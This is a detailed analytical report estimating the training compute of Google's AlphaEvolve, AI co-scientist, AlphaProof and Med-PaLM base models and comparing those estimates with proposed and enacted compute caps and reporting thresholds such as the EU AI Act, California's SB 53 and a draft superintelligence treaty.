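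The newest system is AlphaProof Code, which Google announced on 10 November 2026. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal. The title mentions only Gemini, without a version. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted article on a German smart-home site, identifies the base model as "Gemini Carbon". This is at best a lead to check, because the article also puts the proof at over six million lines, about twice Google's figure.

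## AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist: Gemini 2.0, with no published figures

Google has not published the training compute of Gemini 2.0, or the figures that outsiders would need to calculate it. The larger of AlphaEvolve's two base models, Gemini 2.0 Pro, probably took more than 10^25 FLOP and may have taken more than 10^26. The smaller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably took between 10^24 and 10^25. These are judgements about what is plausible, much weaker than the estimates for PaLM or even for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google also hasn't said which Gemini 2.0 model AI co-scientist used.

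### How AlphaEvolve uses the two models

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. For example, if the problem is to find the largest graph with some property, the function runs the program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property and returns the graph's size.

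AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. Gemini replies with changes to the parent, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
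5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where the program can become a parent in turn.

The database favours programs with high scores but also keeps a variety of others, so that the search doesn't only refine one idea. AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages, starting with easy cases and dropping any program that fails them.

Novikov and colleagues said in their announcement of AlphaEvolve that Flash's quick suggestions added breadth to the search and Pro's occasional better ones added depth. They did not say what share of requests went to each model.

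AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Gemini improved a standard search program over 15 rounds of changes, which included adding random noise and rewriting the function that measures progress. The improved program, rather than Gemini itself, then found the 48-multiplication method. Like AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve checks every result automatically, so a bad suggestion can only waste time.

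AlphaEvolve has also cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into pieces that suit Google's chips, which made that operation 23% faster on average. The chips do the same multiplication at higher utilisation, so the 6ND rule would give the same FLOP count as before.

### Would a smaller model have been enough?

A compute cap might have allowed Flash but forbidden Pro, so it matters how well AlphaEvolve works without its larger model. Novikov and colleagues tested this in an ablation, which removes parts of a system one at a time to measure how much each contributes. On the matrix multiplication task, they compared the full system with five reduced versions. One used a single small language model instead of the mixture of models. The other four each removed either the evolution, the background information in the prompts, the system's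 ability to improve its own instructions, or its ability to change the whole program.

Novikov and colleagues ran each version three times from different random starting points and plotted its score, averaged over all the matrix sizes, against the share of the compute budget it had used. The full system beat every reduced version, including the one with the small model. They describe each component's contribution as significant.

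That evidence is useful but limited. The AlphaEvolve paper shows the results only as curves, without numbers, and doesn't name the small model, so it may not have been Flash. The curves stop at the end of the compute budget, so it's unclear whether the small model would have caught up with more time. A second ablation, on how many equal spheres can touch a central one, didn't include a small-model version.

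A later paper on AlphaEvolve, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), suggests that a cheaper model can sometimes solve a problem with less total compute. On one problem, AlphaEvolve needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with an expensive one, so the cheap model used less compute overall if each call took less than half as much. High-end models alone also sometimes did worse than a mixture of high-end and cheap models.

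FunSearch, the system that AlphaEvolve replaced, used only small models. It needed millions of suggestions where AlphaEvolve needs thousands, and it did not benefit from larger models. But it could change only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any language. A larger model probably helps more when it has more code and background to work with. Google could probably still have built AlphaEvolve under a cap that restricted it to small models, but the system would have been weaker or slower on some problems.

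### Which Gemini 2.0 does co-scientist use?

Gottweis and colleagues used "Gemini 2.0 models" for all of co-scientist's agents. The Gemini 2.0 family includes Pro, Flash and a cheaper version called Flash-Lite (*LLMs4All*, 2025), so all the agents may have used one model, or each may have used the model that suited its task.

Gottweis and colleagues are more precise about other models. They compared co-scientist with Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental and with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental 12-19, a reasoning model. They clearly had access to large and small versions of Gemini 2.0, but this doesn't show which version ran the agents.

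If even one agent used Pro, co-scientist depended on a model that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If all of them used Flash, its base model may have taken several times less compute. Pro seems a little more likely, since Google was trying to show how good the hypotheses could be and was willing to spend a lot of compute on them. But that is a guess about Google's priorities, and the large number of calls is also a reason to choose Flash, the less expensive model.

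### Compute used on each problem

Co-scientist makes so many calls because it ranks its hypotheses in a tournament. Gemini compares two hypotheses at a time, often through a simulated debate, and each hypothesis gains or loses rating points as a chess player would. Another agent rewrites the best ones, and the new versions enter the tournament. Gemini has to process and generate more text for every review, debate and rewrite.

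It's possible to compare this test-time compute with training compute without knowing the size of the model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and training takes about 6. If Google trained a model with N active parameters on D tokens, and the finished model then processes T tokens, the ratio of the two is:

2NT ÷ 6ND = T ÷ 3D

Suppose that Google trained Gemini 2.0 on 10 trillion tokens and that one long co-scientist run processes a billion. Neither number is published, but they give an idea of the scale:

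10^9 ÷ (3 × 10^13) = 1/30,000

On these assumptions, a single run adds almost nothing to the compute already spent on training, but 30,000 such runs would double it.

The calculation for AlphaEvolve also has to include the evaluation functions, which can take more compute than the language models. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. On a TPU v6e chip at its full speed of 918 × 10^12 FLOP/s, that would be:

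100 × 3,600 × (9.18 × 10^14) = 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP

A thousand such candidates would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Most searches must take far less, because the evaluation functions for mathematical problems are usually simple and chips rarely run at full speed. In some uses, though, the evaluation function trains and tests a machine-learning model. A regulator would presumably count that as training compute for the new model rather than for Gemini.

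The extra compute improved co-scientist's ratings, but these come from the system's own judgements. Human experts ranked it against three other models on 11 research goals, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues report that two newer reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with co-scientist in its own ratings while using much less compute.

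### Gemini 2.0 Pro: above 10^25, but no figure

Epoch AI includes Gemini 2.0 Pro in its list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP but gives no estimate for it. Eight of the 33 have no estimate, all from Google or OpenAI. Only the two oldest of Google's six models on the list, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have one.

This is because Google has gradually published less about its models. It disclosed both inputs to the 6ND rule for PaLM, but only scattered details about the first large Gemini models. Epoch AI could use neither of its two direct methods for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it lacked the model and dataset sizes for one and the number of chips and training time for the other. IT之家 notes that AI companies generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

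Epoch AI used benchmark imputation for 1.5 Pro but decided against it for 2.0 Pro, because the curves overestimate the compute of newer models and 2.0 Pro came out later than the other models whose compute it had imputed. Suppose 2.0 Pro's scores matched 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the curves. The true figure would be 2 × 10^25 if better training methods had halved the compute needed for those scores, and 10^25, right at the limit, if they had cut it to a quarter. Nobody can tell how far off the curves are without knowing how efficient Google's training was.

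Instead, Epoch AI gave two reasons for putting Gemini 2.0 Pro above 10^25 FLOP, and labelled the judgement "speculative". The first is that 2.0 Pro performs at least as well as 1.5 Pro on benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because 1.5 Pro may have taken less than 10^25 FLOP. Even if it took more, Google could have used better methods to match its performance with less compute.

The second reason is that Google had plenty of chips, and this is more convincing. Assume a run of 90 days at 40% utilisation. One TPU v6e would perform:

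(90 × 86,400) × (9.18 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Google would therefore need only about 3,500 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP. It used 4,000 of them for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run. With the older TPU v4, Google would need about 11,700 chips, a fifth of the number it reportedly used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google was competing to have the best model, and with this much hardware it would have had little reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI is probably right about 2.0 Pro, although its argument shows only that Google could have used this much compute.

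The same calculation is less conclusive for 10^26 FLOP. Google would have needed about 35,000 v6e chips or 117,000 v4 chips for 90 days, which is possible but not certain.

Epoch AI also puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute above 10^25 FLOP but gives no specific estimate. Because 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, Epoch AI can't impute its compute from benchmark scores. It instead assumed that Google had built 2.5 Pro on a model at least as capable as 1.5 Pro, and again cited Google's computing resources.

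### The estimate of 6 to 9 × 10^26

A much higher estimate comes from a discussion on an online forum. Its author noticed that Google released Gemini 2.0 at about the same time as it announced the general availability of clusters of 100,000 TPU v6e chips, and reasoned that Google probably had several such clusters and could have used them for Gemini. The author put the contribution of each cluster at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The post doesn't give the training time or utilisation behind this number, but three months at 40%, which the author used for an OpenAI model in the same post, come close to it:

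100,000 × (90 × 86,400) × (9.18 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP

Two or three clusters would then give 6 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, after rounding.

The arithmetic is fine, but nearly all of the inputs are guesses. The chip's speed is the only one with a published source.

- **The clusters.** Google said that clusters of this size existed, not that it had trained Gemini 2.0 on them. The timing is also awkward. A three-month run, followed by the 60 days that Cottier and colleagues allow for testing and writing up a model, would have to start about five months before the release. Google may well have had the chips before its customers did, but nobody outside the company knows how many were running by then.
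- **The number of clusters.** The author assumed that Google linked two or three of them for a single run, based on remarks by Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, that suggested this might be possible. Google did train Gemini 1.0 Ultra across several data centres, so it had the experience, but that doesn't tell us how many clusters it used this time.
- **The training time and utilisation.** Neither is known. A run of 60 days at 30% utilisation would halve the estimate for each cluster.
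- **The model.** The author was unsure whether this compute had gone into Gemini 2.0 Pro, or into a larger "Ultra" model that Google had not announced.

The last of these matters most for AlphaEvolve, because even if Google did perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in one run, that run might not have produced Pro.

The author also cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a tenfold increase in compute per generation was a good number. Ten times the author's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 8 × 10^25, is 8 × 10^26, which falls within the range. But Hassabis was describing a reasonable pace for engineers, not reporting a model's compute. Google had also just departed from that pace, since Gemini 1.5 Pro took less compute than 1.0 Ultra.

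Changing the assumptions shows how little the method can tell us:

| TPU v6e chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 90 | 40% | 8.6 × 10^26 |
| 200,000 | 90 | 40% | 5.7 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 40% | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 30% | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 30% | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 60 | 30% | 1.4 × 10^25 |

A total of 10^26 FLOP or more was certainly achievable at the time. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, a model of the same generation, and grades that estimate "high-precision". But it estimates only 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was also very large for its time, so the estimates for rival models don't settle how much compute Gemini 2.0 Pro used either. A range of 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, with the top equal to one full cluster, seems more reasonable than the forum estimate, but there is no good basis for picking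 a number within it.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Even less is known about Flash. Google describes it as its fastest and most efficient model, which suggests it has fewer active parameters than Pro, but neither its active parameter count nor its number of training tokens is known.

The 6ND rule can at least show what it would take for Flash to reach a given total:

| Active parameters (assumed) | Tokens needed for 10^24 FLOP | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
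|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |
| 30 billion | 5.6 trillion | 56 trillion |
| 100 billion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |

Developers at the time were training models on roughly 10 to 30 trillion tokens. With 30 billion active parameters, training Flash would have taken between 1.8 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Flash would have needed around 100 billion active parameters to pass 10^25 FLOP, which seems like a lot for a model that Google markets for its speed. With 10 billion active parameters or fewer, training could have taken less than 10^24 FLOP, but only if Google used fewer than about 17 trillion tokens.

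Flash is not on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25. Its absence is consistent with a smaller figure but doesn't prove one, because Epoch AI found another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't rule out being above it.

Google may also have distilled Flash from a larger model, as it did with Gemini Nano. If so, a cap that prevented Google from training the larger model would have affected Flash, even if Flash's own training run stayed well under the cap.

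### Does Anthropic's disclosure apply to Google?

Anthropic's statement about its Claude models is the best recent evidence on how outside estimates compare with a secretive developer's real figures. Kaplan gave the ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 models and wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models took "considerably less" than the ceiling. The thread also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so the total isn't low just because Anthropic left those stages out.

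Anthropic's data also suggests one reason why estimates of compute from test scores go wrong. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An outsider with only the scores would have inferred that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining each time. Reinforcement learning takes compute too, so the three totals weren't necessarily equal, but the scores were a poor guide to them. If Google improved Gemini 2.0 Pro in a similar way, that is another reason not to estimate its compute from benchmarks.

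Estimates based on hardware can also be wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the compute of large models from chips and prices, had put the original training of Claude Opus 4.x at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, Nesov considered a figure four times lower. One factor of two comes from assuming 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000. The other comes from assuming that Anthropic trained the model with 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half the speed of 8-bit ones. The lower figure is still a guess, but it shows how two ordinary assumptions can make an estimate four times too high.

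If the forum estimate for Gemini 2.0 were also four times too high, the true figure would be 1.5 to 2.3 × 10^26, still above 10^26. An error that large is plausible if Google used fewer chips than the author assumed. It could not come from the number format in the same way, because the author already assumed 16-bit numbers.

Anthropic's experience shouldn't be applied directly to Google, partly because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than other developers do. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this in a post summarised by IT之家, although he admitted that the company can't see its rivals' data. If he is right, Google needs more compute than Anthropic for a model of the same ability, and outsiders would overestimate Google's compute by less. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but it also said that the lower reporting threshold it now supports could affect it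 more than most other developers, which is not in its interest.

Kaplan's ceiling applies to models released in 2026, while Google was using Gemini 2.0 in co-scientist by February 2025. A developer could do more with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 than when Google trained Gemini 2.0. Google also makes its own chips and may have felt less pressure to economise on compute.

Kaplan's statement also doesn't show that Epoch AI's estimates were wrong. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 at between 3.4 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, all below 10^26. Only its speculative figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is higher. All four models came out before 2026, so Kaplan's ceiling doesn't cover them. It would be a mistake to use his remark to scale down the estimates for Google's models.

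It does justify more doubt about any estimate that assumes very good results require a very large model. That counts against the forum's estimate of 6 to 9 × 10^26 for Gemini 2.0. It matters much less for the claim that 2.0 Pro took more than 10^25, because Google could have reached that with a few thousand chips.

### Replacing Gemini 2.0

Both systems can use models other than Gemini 2.0. AlphaEvolve works with any language model that can suggest changes to code, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with better models. Other developers have built open-source systems that follow AlphaEvolve's approach, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

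Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. Google Cloud describes the service's language models as a "configurable mixture" of those available on its Gemini Enterprise platform, but doesn't name them. So by late 2026, AlphaEvolve no longer has a fixed pair of base models, and its training compute depends on the mixture in use.

Co-scientist is just as flexible. In a revised version of their paper, Gottweis and colleagues call the design "model-agnostic" and give Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as examples of models it could use without retraining the whole system. However, they ran the paper's experiments on Gemini 2.0, and their list of compatible models doesn't establish that Google has switched to a newer one.

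Google has probably moved both systems to newer models. Its mathematicians were already using Gemini 3.1 Pro for AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026, and Google would have little reason to keep the research systems on a model from the winter of 2024–25. The estimates for Gemini 2.0 therefore apply to the published results, such as the 48-multiplication method and co-scientist's drug candidates for leukaemia, but may not apply to the systems a customer would get today.

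This flexibility also means that a cap would not have had to stop either project completely. If Google had been unable to train Gemini 2.0 Pro, it could have run the same loop or tournament on a smaller model. For AlphaEvolve, the ablation suggests that the results would have been worse on at least one task. There is less evidence for co-scientist, because the ablations that Gottweis and colleagues describe change the agents, their tools and their prompts rather than the size of the underlying model.

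## Which systems exceed limits of 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped Google from training PaLM, and almost certainly PaLM 2 and the larger Gemini models too. A cap of 10^26 would have allowed all of them, except perhaps Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The estimates for PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are too close to 10^25 to tell whether a cap at that level would have blocked them. These conclusions assume that a regulator counts only the compute used to train the base model itself. Some rules count more or less than that, and for AlphaProof the choice can change the total by a factor of more than 100.

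### Where the levels come from

The caps discussed here are all proposals. The strictest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superhuman AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training after pretraining) above 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, uses a cap of 10^27 FLOP as an example.

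Governments have so far preferred reporting thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add another at 10^23. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, both use 10^26.

| Level (FLOP) | Source | Kind | Effect above the level | Status |
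|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | draft treaty | permission | inspectors must approve the training | proposal |
| 10^23 | draft treaty | cap | no post-training | proposal |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | reporting threshold | developer must document the model and its data | in force |
| 10^24 | draft treaty | cap | no training | proposal |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | reporting threshold | developer must notify the Commission and manage risks | in force |
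| 10^25 | Aguirre's example | reporting threshold | developer must register the training run | proposal |
| 10^26 | US executive order | reporting threshold | developer had to report training and safety tests | revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | reporting threshold | developer must publish safety information and report incidents | in force since January 2026 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's example | cap | no training | proposal |

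Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They expect models below 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, and they wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

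The 10^24 limit fits the draft's hardware rules, which would let people keep up to 16 H100s' worth of chips without monitoring. The team calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the limit on unmonitored chips would be impractical. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit all of its training code and data and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors.

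The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is only indicative, and a model that can do nothing but play chess is not general-purpose even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

The higher EU threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it, but that the Commission hadn't committed to this. The version of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. A few days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026)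 says the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

A developer that ignores the EU threshold could lose access to the European market. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Google had already released the base models compared here, so it had no duties under the threshold while training them.

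The American executive order may never have applied to a finished model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the month before xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Gemini 2.0 Pro could have passed 10^26 FLOP earlier, but Epoch AI has no figure for it. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of Google's four systems is built on such a model.

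Aguirre's example also limits a developer to 10^20 FLOP/s when running a trained model. Reaching that limit would take about 109,000 TPU v6e chips at full speed, so an AlphaEvolve search or a co-scientist tournament is very unlikely to reach it.

### The base models against the four levels

In the table below, the number in brackets is the error factor, which is how many times too high or too low the estimate would have to be for the model to fall on the other side of the limit. "Probably" marks a judgement made without an estimate.

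| Model | Used in | Estimate (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's prover | AlphaProof | about 1.1 × 10^24 | above (11) | undecided (1.1 above) | below (9) | below (90) |
| PaLM | Med-PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | above (25) | above (2.5) | below (4) | below (40) |
| PaLM 2 | Med-PaLM 2 | 7.3 × 10^24 | above (73) | above (7.3) | undecided (1.4 below) | below (14) |
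| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AlphaProof's translator | 1.6 × 10^25 | above (160) | above (16) | undecided (1.6 above) | below (6.3) |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | 5 × 10^25 | above (500) | above (50) | above (5) | undecided (2 below) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | AlphaEvolve, perhaps AI co-scientist | none | above | probably above | probably below | below |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | AlphaEvolve, perhaps AI co-scientist | none | above | above | probably above | undecided |

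The certainty of a verdict depends on both its error factor and the quality of the compute estimate. PaLM is only 2.5 times above 10^24 FLOP, but its verdict is one of the safest in the table because Google published the model's size and token count, so the total is accurate to within about 3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a larger margin at 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 6.3, but its verdict is less certain because the estimate comes from test scores and could easily be off by a factor of two.

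PaLM 2 would pass 10^25 FLOP if Google had trained it on 4.9 trillion tokens instead of the 3.6 trillion in the leaked documents. The leaked count is, if anything, more likely to be too low, while the estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is more likely to be too high. It's therefore quite possible that PaLM 2 was above 10^25 and Gemini 1.5 Pro below it, the reverse of what the estimates show.

Google could use its own records to settle whether PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro exceed 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission lets a developer use any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a reported 7.3 × 10^24 for PaLM 2 would stay below the limit, at no more than 9.5 × 10^24, and a reported 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro would stay above it, at no less than 1.1 × 10^25. Of the outside estimates in the table, only PaLM's is clearly that accurate.

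Hardware estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra ranged from 2.5 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is more likely below the 10^26 limit than above it, but this is uncertain. It is much more certain that the model exceeds 10^25, since even the low estimate is 2.5 times that limit.

Gemini 2.0 Pro has no error factor because nobody has a well-founded estimate of its training compute. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Google would have needed about 35,000 TPU v6e chips for 90 days, roughly 40 times the chip time of AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run. Google could probably have supplied that many chips, but it hasn't published how many it used or for how long.

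The forum estimate of 6 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP would have to be at least six times too high for the model to fall below the 10^26 limit. That would be a big error for most estimates, but this one is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's figures for rival models from the same few months fall on both sides of the limit.

### Whether fine-tuning inherits the base model's compute

Google turned PaLM into Med-PaLM with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP of further training, which is far below 10^23. Med-PaLM's total is above 10^24 FLOP only if it includes the compute used to train PaLM.

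*Keep the Future Human* counts the base model's training compute toward a fine-tuned model's total, along with the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. SB 53 similarly counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

In the EU, how a fine-tuned model is counted depends on who does the fine-tuning. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model, so Med-PaLM would count as a later stage of PaLM, with PaLM's total compute. If another company had modified PaLM, it would take on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of PaLM's original compute, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Google's fine-tuning used less than 1/160 of that amount.

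Outside companies that fine-tune a model often won't know how much compute its original training took. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission substitutes its own thresholds, which makes the limit for fine-tuning a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The fine-tuning for Med-PaLM 2 took at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would fall below even the lower limit of 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below these limits, according to its *General FAQ*.

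Under the draft treaty, by contrast, when a model was trained matters more than its total compute. Scher and colleagues classify as post-training "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force", and cap it at 10^23 FLOP. If Google had already trained PaLM by then, it could have made Med-PaLM without asking for permission, because the fine-tuning was below the 10^22 FLOP level at which inspectors get involved. If it hadn't, the 10^24 FLOP cap would have prevented it from training PaLM, so Med-PaLM would have had no base model.

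The post-training cap leaves a fair amount of room for this kind of work. For a model of PaLM's size, it would allow:

10^23 ÷ (6 × (5.4 × 10^11)) = 31 billion tokens

That is about 19 times what Google used for Flan-PaLM. Scher and colleagues set the limit with openly released models in mind. They think a coalition could prevent large modifications to models already on the internet, though they don't think anyone can stop people from using them.

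The draft also allows exceptions for medical technology, among other uses, and these can include training above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Med-PaLM would be a natural candidate. PaLM would be harder to exempt, because Google trained it on general text before anyone adapted it for medicine, and the treaty is meant to prevent new general models. Either the United States or China could veto such an exception.

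AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist could have continued under the draft if Google had trained Gemini 2.0 before the draft took effect, because it lets developers keep running old models. But the draft also restricts research that makes AI training more effective. Google used AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training time, which might well count as such research, no matter how little compute AlphaEvolve used.

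### Synthetic data, search and combined models

Developers increasingly use one model to generate training data for another. The EU gives two answers on whether the compute used to generate that data counts toward the second model's training compute, which is a separate question from how to count fine-tuning.

For the 10^23 criterion, the European Commission counts only "compute directly contributing to parameter updates". For the 10^25 threshold, it counts "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This wider count includes the forward passes that generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. It also includes the compute used to generate data that the developer discards, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

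Even the wider count leaves some things out. A developer need not include:

- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research that only taught the staff something
- the training of a larger model used for distillation
- the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory

The last exclusion lowers the estimate for PaLM from 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to 2.5 × 10^24. The draft treaty measures compute by the operations actually done, so a literal reading would give the higher figure. Both figures are between 10^24 and 10^25, so PaLM exceeds the same limits either way.

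The EU's exclusion for distillation matters more. If Google distilled Gemini 2.0 Flash from Gemini 2.0 Pro, which it hasn't confirmed, the EU would leave Pro's training out of Flash's total. *Keep the Future Human* would include it, because it counts the training of "the larger model used to provide synthetic data or other training input". Including Pro's training would move Flash's total from probably below 10^25 FLOP to probably above it.

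Even in the EU, Flash might come closer to the threshold than its own training would suggest. If a teacher with 200 billion active parameters read 10 trillion tokens to supply its predictions, the forward passes would take:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

Both inputs are assumptions, and the Commission doesn't explicitly say that such passes count, although they probably do under its general rule. With 30 billion active parameters and the same 10 trillion tokens, Flash's own training would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the teacher's passes could take more compute than Flash's own training.

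Another possible rule would add up the training compute of all the models a system uses. The Commission does this when a developer merges the parameters of several models or starts training from an existing model's parameters. AlphaEvolve does neither, since Flash and Pro remain separate. Adding them anyway would make little difference at the 10^26 limit. Flash probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, so it could push the total over the limit only if Pro alone had used more than 9 × 10^25.

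Developers couldn't get under either limit by switching to 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Scher and colleagues use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### AlphaProof: from 10^23 to more than 10^25

Counting rules matter most for AlphaProof, because its prover is small and most of the compute went into generating its training data. Each row in this table counts everything in the row above plus something more.

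| What the total includes | Total (FLOP) | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover's pretraining | 1.3 × 10^23 | above | below | below |
| Parameter updates during reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^23 | above | below | below |
| The search for proofs to learn from | 7.6 × 10^23 to 2.7 × 10^24 | above | undecided | below |
| Gemini's translations of the problems | 1.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24 | above | probably above | below |
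| The training of Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 2 × 10^25 | above | above | probably above |

Only parameter updates count toward the EU's lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP, and the prover's updates used 1.6 × 10^23. The prover also writes code, which the European Commission treats as a kind of text. But it can do little except prove theorems in Lean, so it would most likely fall outside the rules for the same reason as the chess model.

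If the prover counted as general-purpose, the Commission would compare the wider total with 10^25 FLOP. The translations are synthetic data, so that total would include the compute used to produce them unless Google had made the whole collection public. The total is at most 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold is about 1.7 times higher. The compute used to train Gemini 1.5 Pro would probably not count. The exclusion for distillation doesn't quite fit, because the prover didn't learn to imitate Gemini, but it would be odd to exclude the training compute of a model that the prover imitated and include that of a model that only translated its training problems.

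*Keep the Future Human* has the opposite rule, and would include Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if supplying translated problems counts as providing "training input". Gemini would then account for most of the total. Google would have to register the run because the total is above 10^25 FLOP, but it would be only about one-fiftieth of the 10^27 cap. If the Gemini estimate is too high by a factor of four, the total is below 10^25.

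The draft treaty limits each training run separately, so whether a system exceeds the limits depends largely on how the treaty defines its terms. The prover's pretraining used between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so Google would have needed permission for it. Scher and colleagues define post-training as any training run after a model's pretraining, so the reinforcement learning is subject to the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training, which it exceeds by a factor of 6 to 25.

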